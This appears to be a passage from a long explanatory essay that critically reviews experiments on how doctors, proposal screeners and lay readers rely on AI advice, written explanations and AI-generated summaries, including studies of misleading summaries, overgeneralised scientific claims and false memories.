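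Physicians can also lose accuracy by being less ready to follow the AI. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. The correct diagnosis was among their three about 60% of the time, so many seem to have listed the AI's suggestion without putting it first. By the definitions used for other tasks, this is underreliance. However, the researchers had chosen photos on which the AI did well. In their own tests, its average accuracy across the main disease categories was about 48%, so it would have been sensible for physicians to treat its suggestions as possibilities rather than final diagnoses.

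Written AI explanations helped physicians judge whether their own answers were right. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had explanations (0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). This matters because a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

In Khanna and colleagues' results, the students who lost most when the AI was wrong had above-average knowledge and appropriate doubts about their answers. They lost 12.4 points because of explanations in those cases. Overconfident students with less knowledge gained 9.9 points on balance. These subgroups come from an exploratory analysis, but the pattern makes sense, since people who know more have more right answers to give up. Someone with strong knowledge may be hard to mislead once they have a firm diagnosis, but quite easy to mislead while they are still hesitating.

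### Better explanations or better answers

Of the three experiments, the one by Spitzer and colleagues had the most encouraging result for explanations. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The plain output gave one diagnosis with little or no justification, the ranked list gave five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, and the step-by-step output gave one diagnosis with a longer account of the reasoning behind it. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for each of 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

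| Output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (80% counting all five) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the step-by-step gain was statistically significant. The advantage of step-by-step output over plain output, 7.2 points, only just reached significance (p = .040).

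The difficulty is that the researchers gave GPT-4 different instructions, which changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. One patient had a tumour in an eye that had been blind for years and signs of cancer in her liver and spine. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed melanoma of the eye that had spread. When asked for a ranked list, it put another cancer first and left melanoma off the list.

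The step-by-step output was correct on one more of the 20 cases than the plain output. Each case counts for five percentage points of accuracy, so if nearly all radiologists got that case right with good advice and few did with bad advice, it would account for more than half of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the AI's correctness from the effect of its explanations. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right, the step-by-step group still did better than the plain group (p = .016). In cases where the three outputs were equally correct, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with plain output and 95.8% with the ranked list, and step-by-step explanations had no significant effect.

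That second analysis appears to cover only about eight fairly easy cases, so it could have missed a real benefit. But the ranked list, which did worst overall, did slightly better than the other formats when the AI's answers were equally good. This suggests the accuracy of the advice explains much of the difference between formats.

Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists accepted more of the AI's right diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave plain output. They think the reasoning also helped radiologists notice when the AI was wrong, but their figures give little support to this. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with plain output. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which would be odd if they were using the reasoning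 to decide.

More worryingly, radiologists who saw the ranked list followed its first diagnosis in most of the seven cases where it was wrong, although the right diagnosis was second in three of them. Two-sided explanations seemed to make people think twice in the exam study, but listing alternatives did not appear to do so here. A list of five may look complete, which gives a radiologist less reason to think of a sixth possibility. However, the wrong answers differed between formats, and those on the ranked list may have been more believable.

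Khanna and colleagues tested another way of showing alternatives. Half the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw probabilities for two drugs, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. The researchers expected the probabilities to make wrong explanations less harmful, but the harm was 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without. They conclude that stating uncertainty backfires, but the difference between these two effects could be due to chance. Students who read an explanation for wrong advice gave the right drug 11.6% if they had also seen probabilities, and 7.3% if they had not. So the probabilities did not stop explanations from misleading students, but students who saw them ended up no worse.

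### Judging before or after seeing the AI

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a human-first or an AI-first procedure, and both groups judged each photo twice. Human-first participants committed to a judgement before they saw the AI's advice. AI-first participants saw the photo with the advice, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the AI's errors did more harm when people saw its advice first. Among lay people, the share who deferred to it completely was 8.4 percentage points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among physicians given written explanations, the share was 19 points higher, which the paper describes as a weak point in the protection that expertise gives. But the study split 153 physicians among eight conditions, so 19 points amounts to about four people.

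Final accuracy was almost the same in both procedures, for lay people (p = .650) and for physicians (p = .572). If AI-first participants did worse when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly better when it was right. The choice between the procedures, much like the choice of whether to show explanations, then depends on how accurate the AI is and how harmful its errors are. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which advice improved diagnoses when doctors saw it before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped when they saw it afterwards.

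Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. All of Khanna and colleagues' students answered first, and those who had been right still lost 14.4 points when a wrong recommendation came with an explanation. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, and such a group might have lost even more. Answering first may work better if people have to defend their answer, or if the AI then suggests what they have missed instead of giving a verdict. According to Zewe, Xu's team favours the second approach.

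### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

All three experiments used explanations from models of the GPT-4 generation, the best available in 2023 and 2024. Current systems are much better at diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents. The system starts from a patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 cases from an emergency department, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians scored 46.8%.

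Most of this ability comes from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short instruction scored 78.9% on the difficult cases without the coordinating system. The physicians worked alone, but specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, so the gap between the system and the people who usually treat these patients would probably be smaller.

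A doctor who rejects advice from an AI this accurate risks losing correct diagnoses. Suppose the AI is right in 83 of 100 cases. If she rejects one in ten of its right answers, she loses about eight correct diagnoses. To match the AI's accuracy, she must not only notice its errors but also find the right diagnosis in about half of the 17 cases it gets wrong. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rejected about 70% of the wrong step-by-step diagnoses but still scored below the AI alone. Since they also rejected about 8% of the right ones, they must have found the correct diagnosis in less than a third of the cases that the AI got wrong.

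People with the AI's help also scored lower than the AI alone in the other experiments. Xu and colleagues describe the lay people as too deferential, but they reached 75.8% with the AI's help and would have scored 83.3% by accepting every prediction. The students with explanations averaged 70% to 72%, slightly below GPT-4o's 73%. None of these groups met the standard that Bansal and colleagues proposed, which is that people with an AI should do better than the AI alone.

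They had no good way of knowing how accurate the AI was, so it doesn't follow that they should have accepted all its answers. People who accept every answer from unfamiliar tools will sometimes be using a bad one. Deferring makes sense when someone has measured the system's accuracy on similar patients, found it clearly higher than the user's own, and checked that its errors are not unusually dangerous. A lay person with a photo and a general-purpose chatbot rarely has this information, so a doctor's examination is usually a better check than their own opinion of the AI's reasons.

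Doctors also supply much of the information a diagnostic AI needs. In Microsoft's simulation, the system received an accurate answer to each question it asked. In a clinic, somebody has to notice that a patient is short of breath or leaving something out, and a doctor who is used to deferring to the AI may look less carefully. If the AI then receives poor information, its accuracy in the simulation is no longer a good guide to how much the doctor should trust it.

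A doctor can often check an AI's suggestion before acting on it. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. An AI that had read the patient's records suggested, correctly, that the cause might be a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart. A doctor who had never considered lupus could look for signs of inflammation before changing the treatment. Her decision would then depend much more on what she found than on how persuasive the AI's explanation was.

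## Screening proposals with and without an AI's written reasons

People who screen funding applications usually can't test an AI's advice the way a doctor can, because nobody yet knows which projects will succeed, and a rejected project may never get the chance to. Screening is also a judgement of importance, since rejected proposals get no further attention.

*The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds start-ups working on social problems. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 applications to MIT Solve's 2024 competition on access to healthcare. They recruited 228 people to screen them, of whom 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates, and 156 were students and recent graduates. Most of the 228 were not experienced evaluators, though press coverage later described them all that way.

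The screeners made 3,002 decisions to pass or fail a proposal. They worked without AI help, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons. Each person worked in two of the conditions, with a countdown of two and a half minutes per proposal.

### Objective and subjective criteria

MIT Solve screens applications by five criteria:

1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible.
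2. The project has at least a prototype.
3. It addresses the competition's question.
4. It depends on technology.
5. It is good enough that an outside reviewer should spend time reading it.

MIT Solve's staff consider the second, third and fourth criteria objective. A screener can look in the application for something the team has built, or ask whether the project would still work without its technology. The staff consider the first and last criteria subjective, and a screener can't tell from any single fact in an application whether it deserves a reviewer's time.

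GPT-4 assessed each criterion separately. The researchers showed it one earlier application that had met the criterion and one that had not, and told it to let nothing through that did not clearly qualify. It then wrote its reasoning and gave a percentage chance that the proposal qualified. The researchers counted anything below 75% as a fail, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The result was 20 passes, 11 fails on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones. The table shows how often screeners passed each kind of proposal:

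| GPT-4's recommendation | Working alone | Bare recommendation | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

GPT-4's recommendation alone had a large effect in every row. Written reasons increased that effect only when GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds (p = .006).

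One likely explanation is that even the bare recommendation showed GPT-4's verdict on each criterion. A screener who sees that a project failed on "prototype" knows what to look for, so 200 words of reasons add little. If the project failed on "quality", she has nothing specific to check, and the reasons give her an argument she may not have had.

Reasons also had less room to lower the pass rate on the objective fails, because screeners who saw only the AI's recommendation already passed just 18% of them. On the subjective fails, adding reasons cut the pass rate by about a fifth. The same relative drop would have lowered the rate on objective fails from 18% to 14%. The actual rate was 21%, but it comes from only 11 proposals, so the difference could be due to chance.

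The experts, who were MIT Solve's staff and affiliates, moved towards GPT-4's subjective rejections about as much as the students did. But when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal and gave reasons, students became about 16 percentage points more likely to pass it, and the experts only about 3.

### What the clicks showed

In three of the four sessions, software recorded screeners' mouse clicks, which Lane and colleagues used to measure engagement. They report that when GPT-4 gave reasons for an objective fail, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. Their regression supports a weaker claim, that the difference GPT-4 made compared with working alone shrank as clicks increased. Among people working alone, those who clicked more were much more likely to fail these proposals. Among people who had the written reasons, the tendency was in the same direction but weaker, so heavy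 clickers agreed with GPT-4 slightly more often, if anything.

On subjective fails, people who saw only the recommendation were more likely to reject a proposal the more they clicked. Lane and colleagues suggest that they were looking for GPT-4's reasons, which the other group already had in writing. But the group with written reasons showed a similar, weaker pattern, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the two groups differed. Click counts also don't distinguish studying the application from studying the AI's comments on it.

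Decision times are more informative. Screeners took about as long per proposal in all three conditions, so any time they spent reading GPT-4's reasons must have left less time for the application itself.

### Judging quality before anyone knows the outcome

Lane and colleagues call the correct rejection of a flawed AI recommendation a productive override. The share of wrong recommendations that people override is 100% minus the false acceptance rate. Overrides alone are a poor sign of good oversight, because people can also override correct recommendations. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted words such as "he" and "she", but these overrides were no more accurate than others.

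Researchers must establish that the AI was wrong before they can call an override productive. Lane and colleagues had no record of which projects succeeded, so they used expert opinion. Their conclusion about written reasons has changed between versions of the paper.

In the early version, MIT Solve's judges rated the 48 proposals, and the researchers compared the ratings of proposals that screeners had passed and failed. On innovativeness, the passed proposals scored 0.15 points higher than the failed ones when screeners worked alone, 0.37 higher with bare recommendations and 0.31 higher with written reasons. GPT-4's recommendations therefore helped screeners pick proposals that the judges liked, whether or not they came with reasons. The paper says that bare recommendations did better than explained ones, but the differences between the two are small enough to be due to chance, and explained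 recommendations did slightly better on feasibility. A conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), also found that screeners did better with either kind of help than alone, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement.

The newest version is less favourable to written reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers' finding that AI recommendations improved decision quality only when they came without explanations. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article on the study by the consultancy Okoone, says that decisions were now compared with the verdict of four experts on which proposals should advance. Written reasons led screeners to pass fewer proposals that the experts would have failed, but also to fail substantially more that the experts would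 have passed.

The experiment appears to be the same, so the change probably comes from the new standard. Neither article gives the size of the effects. Also, finding a significant improvement with bare recommendations and no significant improvement with explained ones doesn't establish that the first group did better than the second. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, a reposted news report, states that explanations degraded human judgement, but it also quotes the researchers as saying that explanations "do not necessarily improve decision-making".

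Whether the trade was bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. MIT Solve normally advances about half of its applications, but people working alone passed 68% of those they screened, so it had some reason to want stricter screening. A weak proposal that gets through wastes a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can still reject it, whereas nobody is likely to find out if a screener wrongly fails a strong one.

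### Unusual proposals

The 2025 version reports signs that written reasons lead people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. GPT-4's instructions make this plausible. It had two earlier applications to compare each proposal with, and a project unlike either would be hard to assess. Because GPT-4 had to fail anything that did not clearly qualify, it would reject such a project when it was only uncertain, and its written reasons would present that uncertainty as an argument against the project.

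The same version found that people agreed with GPT-4 more when its reasons were persuasive and when its assessments on different criteria were consistent with one another. Consistency between five human reviewers would be some evidence that they were right, but GPT-4 wrote all five assessments here, so a misunderstanding of the project could easily affect all of them.

Giving both screeners the same AI advice also weakens a safeguard. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each application separately and discuss it only if they disagree. At the pass rates in the table, two people without AI advice would both fail about 6% of the proposals that GPT-4 rejects on subjective grounds. This rises to 19% with bare recommendations and 31% with written reasons. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because both people would tend to fail the weaker proposals. Many of these proposals may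 deserve to fail, but with AI advice more of them would be rejected without discussion.

An expert panel can't fully measure this harm, because a screener who rejects an unusual project will count as correct if the experts also dislike such projects. Okoone notes that the researchers mention Xerox, which ended its early work on the networking technology Ethernet, as a company that gave up on a valuable idea too soon. Agreement with experts is still a sensible standard for a first screening, which is meant to predict which proposals they will want to read, but it is a much weaker guide to which projects would have worked.

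MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that MIT Solve developed with the same universities to sort applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". With the third category, an application the AI flags as doubtful can at least get a closer look instead of a rejection.

### More persuasive reasons in a simpler task

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which every question had a known answer. The 320 online participants saw short profiles of real people. Half predicted whether a student would pass a course, based on facts such as age, study time, absences and parents' education. The other half predicted whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw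 the prediction alone, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, more persuasive explanations did not increase reliance or reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44). Reliance was highest with neutral explanations, significantly above the prediction alone (p = .03), and declined with the extreme version, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off. People also took longer to answer after reading the extreme version.

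In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which Marusich and colleagues interpret as a loss of discernment. The unchanged accuracy only weakly supports this interpretation. If an AI is right 70% of the time and explanations made people follow both its right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by only two points, and the experiment could easily have missed an increase that small.

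Like the medical experiments, both experiments found that people follow an AI more when it gives reasons, but their results fit less well with a single explanation. Wright reports that Lane and colleagues think persuasive text takes the place of independent checking. But when Marusich and colleagues varied persuasiveness directly, the neutral text increased reliance most. Their participants also had little to check, since they could already see the whole profile and nothing in it could confirm the answer. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right, which should have helped them notice how often the AI was wrong.

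Reading an AI's explanation instead of checking the material may not make people more likely to accept its advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people judging an AI's advice on shift plans. Explanations drew their gaze away from the plan but did not make them accept more of the advice or feel more confident. The simplest account that fits all three studies is that an AI's reasons can make people check less, agree more readily, or both.

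### Reasons for the people affected

An organisation may owe reasons to the people affected by a decision, even if giving them doesn't improve the decision. An applicant who learns that she failed because her project had no prototype can reply that two clinics are already using one. If she is told only that she failed, she has no specific claim to dispute. An appeal may be the only way to discover a wrongful rejection when no later outcome would reveal it.

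The law sometimes requires reasons too. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Harvard Business Review* article, cites European rules that require explanations of significant algorithmic decisions. It also cites a 2023 reminder from the US consumer finance regulator that lenders must give "specific" and "accurate" reasons when they refuse credit with an AI's help.

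Text like GPT-4's does not easily meet the requirement of accuracy, since Lane and colleagues do not regard it as a faithful explanation of the model's verdict. If a screener rejected a project for a different reason, sending the applicant GPT-4's text would misinform her. The screener's own reason would be a better basis for an appeal. An organisation could also keep the AI's reasons on file for auditors without showing them to screeners before they decide.

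However, withholding an AI's reasons from decision-makers can hide bias and make their decisions less accurate. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers with an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. They were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation when explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, which a risk score alone would have hidden. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate.

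But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to ask for the AI's predictions and avoid its explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the bias. An organisation that wants explanations to expose discrimination therefore can't rely on its loan officers to read them, and needs a reader whose pay doesn't depend on the loans.

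## Reading an AI summary instead of the document

MIT Solve's screeners had each application in front of them as well as GPT-4's reasons, but people who ask an AI for a summary often don't open the original. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* describes a field experiment in which one kind of AI summary reduced video views because people got the information from the summary instead. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of American adults said they refer to AI summaries when they search online.

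Suppose the office manager asks a chatbot to summarise a contract for online storage. The summary may leave out a clause that lets the company delete her files if she pays late, so she won't consider that risk. It may turn a promise to try to restore lost files into a promise to restore them, so she will think her files are safer than they are. Or it may give the notice period as thirty days instead of ninety, so she will cancel too late. Researchers have studied all three problems, though more often by examining summaries than by testing the people who read them.

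### What twenty summaries left out

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno, of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, tested how well AI summarises a simple event. They made two 25-second videos in the game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up. The corner has a stop sign in one video and a yield sign in the other. ChatGPT and Gemini each summarised each video five times. According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, the researchers asked for a factual account of at least 300 words that included everything important.

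The researchers had listed 19 central details, and the summaries left out 51.6% of them on average, or nearly ten. Nineteen of the twenty summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that a few even said there was no pedestrian. Every summary has to leave things out, so the average alone means little. But these summaries were about 305 words long for 25 seconds of video, and nearly all of them still omitted the collision, which readers would most want to know about.

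A police supervisor who used such summaries to decide which recordings to watch would have no reason to pick this one. Something similar may happen when code reviewers look mainly where an AI has commented, although reviewers, unlike the supervisor, have the rest of the material on the screen. The researchers counted what the summaries lacked, but they did not test the effect on supervisors, and nobody had to make a decision based on the summaries.

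The count may also be a poor guide to summaries of written documents. The models may have failed to detect the collision because it lasts only a moment in the video, whereas an accident report states it in the text. The study also used only two animated clips, which were almost identical. According to Techno-Science, the researchers want to study summaries of real police recordings next.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured a milder kind of omission in text summaries. They split product reviews and news interviews into thirds and calculated how closely each summary resembled each third. Averaged over six models, 10.12% of summaries were closer to the beginning than to the middle by more than a set margin. If a review opens with praise and then lists faults, such a summary could leave a shopper unaware of the faults.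 However, the researchers chose the margin as a rule of thumb, and people often put their main point first, so some of these summaries may have been good ones.

### Remembering the wrong road sign

Sim and colleagues then tested how an error in a summary affects people who have seen the event. Their design is based on the misinformation effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s: information that people receive after an event can change what they later report remembering about it. In a classic experiment that *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) cites, Loftus and Palmer found that people who had watched a car accident gave different speed estimates depending on the verb in the question. The usual explanation is that memory is reconstructive, a view that *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) also takes. People rebuild an event each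 time they recall it, and a detail they picked up later can become part of the rebuilt version.

The 328 participants watched one of the videos. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a 21-sentence summary by ChatGPT, one sentence per page. Half read a version with the correct road sign, and half read a version in which the researchers had changed the sign, for instance from yield to stop. Everyone then had to name the sign from their memory of the video, not from the text.

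Of those who had read the accurate version, 83.6% named the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading version. Participants had evidently watched the video with some care, because they correctly answered 96.6% of control questions about details the summary did not mention, such as the time of day.

The gap of 39 percentage points is large, and with about 164 people in each half, its margin of error is only about 10 points. The accurate summary may have reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten, which would widen the gap without harming anyone, so the gap doesn't mean that 39% of readers lost a correct memory. A third group that read no summary would show how much of the gap came from such reminders.

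People can also give the same wrong answer for different reasons. One person's memory of the sign may have changed. Another may never have noticed the sign and may have taken the answer from the text. A third may remember a yield sign but trust the written account more. A warning might help the person who still remembers the right sign, but it would come too late for someone whose memory has already changed.

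The researchers tested a kind of warning by telling some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a human transcriber had, although ChatGPT wrote it in both cases. Among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% of those told it was by an AI named the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those told it was by a person. The difference was not significant. But if these groups were about equal in size, each had only about 80 people, so the AI label could have raised that share by as much as 18 points or lowered it somewhat. Participants' trust in AI and their experience with chatbots made no detectable difference either.

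Not every experiment finds that a misleading summary has this effect. In one that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a chatbot that slipped false details into a conversation increased false memories, but a misleading summary alone did not increase them significantly. A written summary may need favourable conditions to change a memory, and Sim and colleagues' experiment had some, including a day's delay and a format that made people read every sentence.

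Because the researchers planted the wrong sign, the experiment can't show how often AI summaries contain errors of this kind, but the twenty summaries give a rough idea. Thirteen of them got at least one central detail wrong, including all ten of Gemini's, which tended to mix up the direction of a turn or the order of events. Twelve contained something invented, such as another vehicle or a reckless manoeuvre.

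Small errors like these are more dangerous than absurd ones. TecnoAndroid recalls an AI-written police report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the recording had picked up a Disney film. No officer would sign that report, but one who reads that the car turned left may come to remember a left turn, and he is the person supposed to correct the report. Eiger told The National she worries that police departments may be using video-summarising tools without testing them rigorously.

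### How a finding loses its conditions

A summary with no wrong details can still mislead by claiming more than the original does. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific abstracts and articles.

One abstract concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It omitted the dose, the 26 weeks, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index. It also called the drug safe, which the original conclusion did not.

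Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a claim. It can turn a finding about a limited group into a claim about everyone of that kind. In an interview with Technology Networks, *Your Favorite AI Chatbot Might Be Exaggerating Scientific Findings*, Peters gives the example of "75% of Dutch students" with a disorder becoming "students" with the disorder. A summary can also turn a past result into a present fact, so that a drug that "was effective" now "is effective", or turn a description into a recommendation. The researchers counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it did any of these and the original did none.

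The clearest results come from 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of these already contained a broad conclusion, so a model could overgeneralise at most 80. The table shows how many it did, first after a simple request for a summary and then after a request that told it not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
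| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Across the whole study, the request roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but acknowledge that the explanation is untested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with the same instruction, so a user can't tell in advance whether it will help or hurt.

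The researchers ran their last tests in March 2025, so all of these models are now old, and we can't infer from these rates how current models behave. The differences between models are more useful. If one model broadens 14 of 80 conclusions and another broadens 71 of the same 80, then shortening a text doesn't have to mean overstating it. The newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect this comes from training in which people rate answers, because raters may prefer a confident statement to a careful one.

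Peters and Chin-Yee counted strictly. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats, and they counted a summary that changed this to "does not significantly increase" the same as one that left out a dose. Many readers would take the two phrases to mean the same thing. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were true, and a general statement about a drug may well be right if other trials support it.

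The study tested no readers, so it can't show that the wording made anyone believe a finding more strongly. Leaving out some conditions probably matters more than changing the tense. Peters gives the example of a summary that doesn't mention that a drug trial included only men. A doctor who reads it could easily assume that the result applies to women, even though some drugs affect them differently.

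### From a change of tone to a purchase

Alessa and colleagues did test readers, though on a much less serious question. They first measured how often AI summaries change a text's tone. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases, averaged over six summarizing models and two kinds of text, Amazon reviews and news interviews.

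Some of those differences are probably mistakes by the classifier. Alessa and colleagues found that its labels matched reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would get different labels even if no summary changed the tone. For three of the six models, the labels differed in only 14.5% to 16% of pairs on product reviews. The classifier's mistakes on a review and its summary are likely to be related, so they should produce different labels in fewer than 15% of pairs, but they could still account for a large part of the differences.

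Tone is also hard to reduce to one label. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, a customer praises a Samsung tablet, complains about its storage and ends by returning it. The classifier labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. A shopper who read both might well find the summary fair, since the customer did return the tablet.

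For the buying test, the researchers picked summaries that had wrongly turned neutral or negative reviews into positive ones. They recruited 70 people. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that participants chose between makers of products such as electric kettles and video doorbells. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summary and in 52% after reading the original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more, or $1.80 on a $40 kettle. They were not spending their own money, and real shoppers can usually look at more than one review.

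According to the paper's abstract, people were 32% more likely to buy after reading an AI summary, but the difference is about 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%. More seriously, the result applies only to summaries with a falsely positive tone. In the earlier version of the paper, which covered four models, only about 4% of product review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. Positive reviews became neutral more often, in 6% to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. If tone affects buying as the experiment suggests, these models' summaries may have discouraged purchases at least as often as they encouraged them.

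The test doesn't completely isolate tone either. The summaries were both shorter and more positive than the reviews, and people may find it easier to decide to buy something after reading a short text. To separate the effects of length and tone, the researchers would have needed a group that read summaries that kept the reviews' tone.

The same paper reports that models "hallucinated", or gave false information, in 60.33% of cases, but this figure comes from a different task. The researchers showed models short descriptions of news events that happened after the models' training data ended, and asked whether the descriptions were true. The figure equals the average share of real events that three small models wrongly judged false: 25% for Llama 3 8B, 65% for Llama 3.2 3B and 91% for Phi-3-mini. These models had no article to summarise and no way of knowing about the events, so the figure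 is not an error rate for summaries.

### Whether a person's summary would do the same

In the memory experiment, people who thought a professional had written the misleading text named the wrong sign about as often as people who thought an AI had. An error is probably as harmful whoever makes it, so it matters more whether people or AI systems make more errors. Sim and colleagues' published results include no human summaries of the videos, though someone asked to describe a 25-second clip seems very unlikely to leave out the collision.

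Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 scientific articles with summaries that experts wrote for doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but a ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. If experts drew a broad conclusion in 30% of summaries, for example, the AI figure would be 68%, a little over twice as many. Medical experts writing for colleagues are also a high standard for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee expect that university press offices, which want attention for their research, overstate findings more often.

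Alessa and colleagues included no human-written summaries in their study. When a reviewer objected, they conceded that they could not tell whether people would do better, but argued that companies use AI where there is too much text for people to summarise. That is a good answer for an online shop with millions of reviews, but not for a police report, which an officer would otherwise have written.

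Press coverage of these studies contains similar mistakes. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* opens with the general claim that customers are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review, and mentions only further down that the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes of tone. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly attributes the 60% hallucination rate to questions about the reviews. TecnoAndroid writes that AI summaries can alter memory permanently, although the participants answered soon after reading. It also writes that more than half of the sample ended up with a false memory, but the figure was 55% of the misled half, and 16% of the people who had read an accurate summary also named the wrong sign. Assuming people wrote these articles, a reader who relied on one would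 have picked up a false or exaggerated claim that didn't come from AI.

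## Wrong AI advice, confidence and lasting false beliefs

Before she consulted the chatbot, the office manager would have told a colleague who asked that she didn't know whether her old files were safe. Afterwards she would have said that they were. Declining to answer when unsure is called suspending judgement. It is useful because someone who admits that she doesn't know can ask a person who does.

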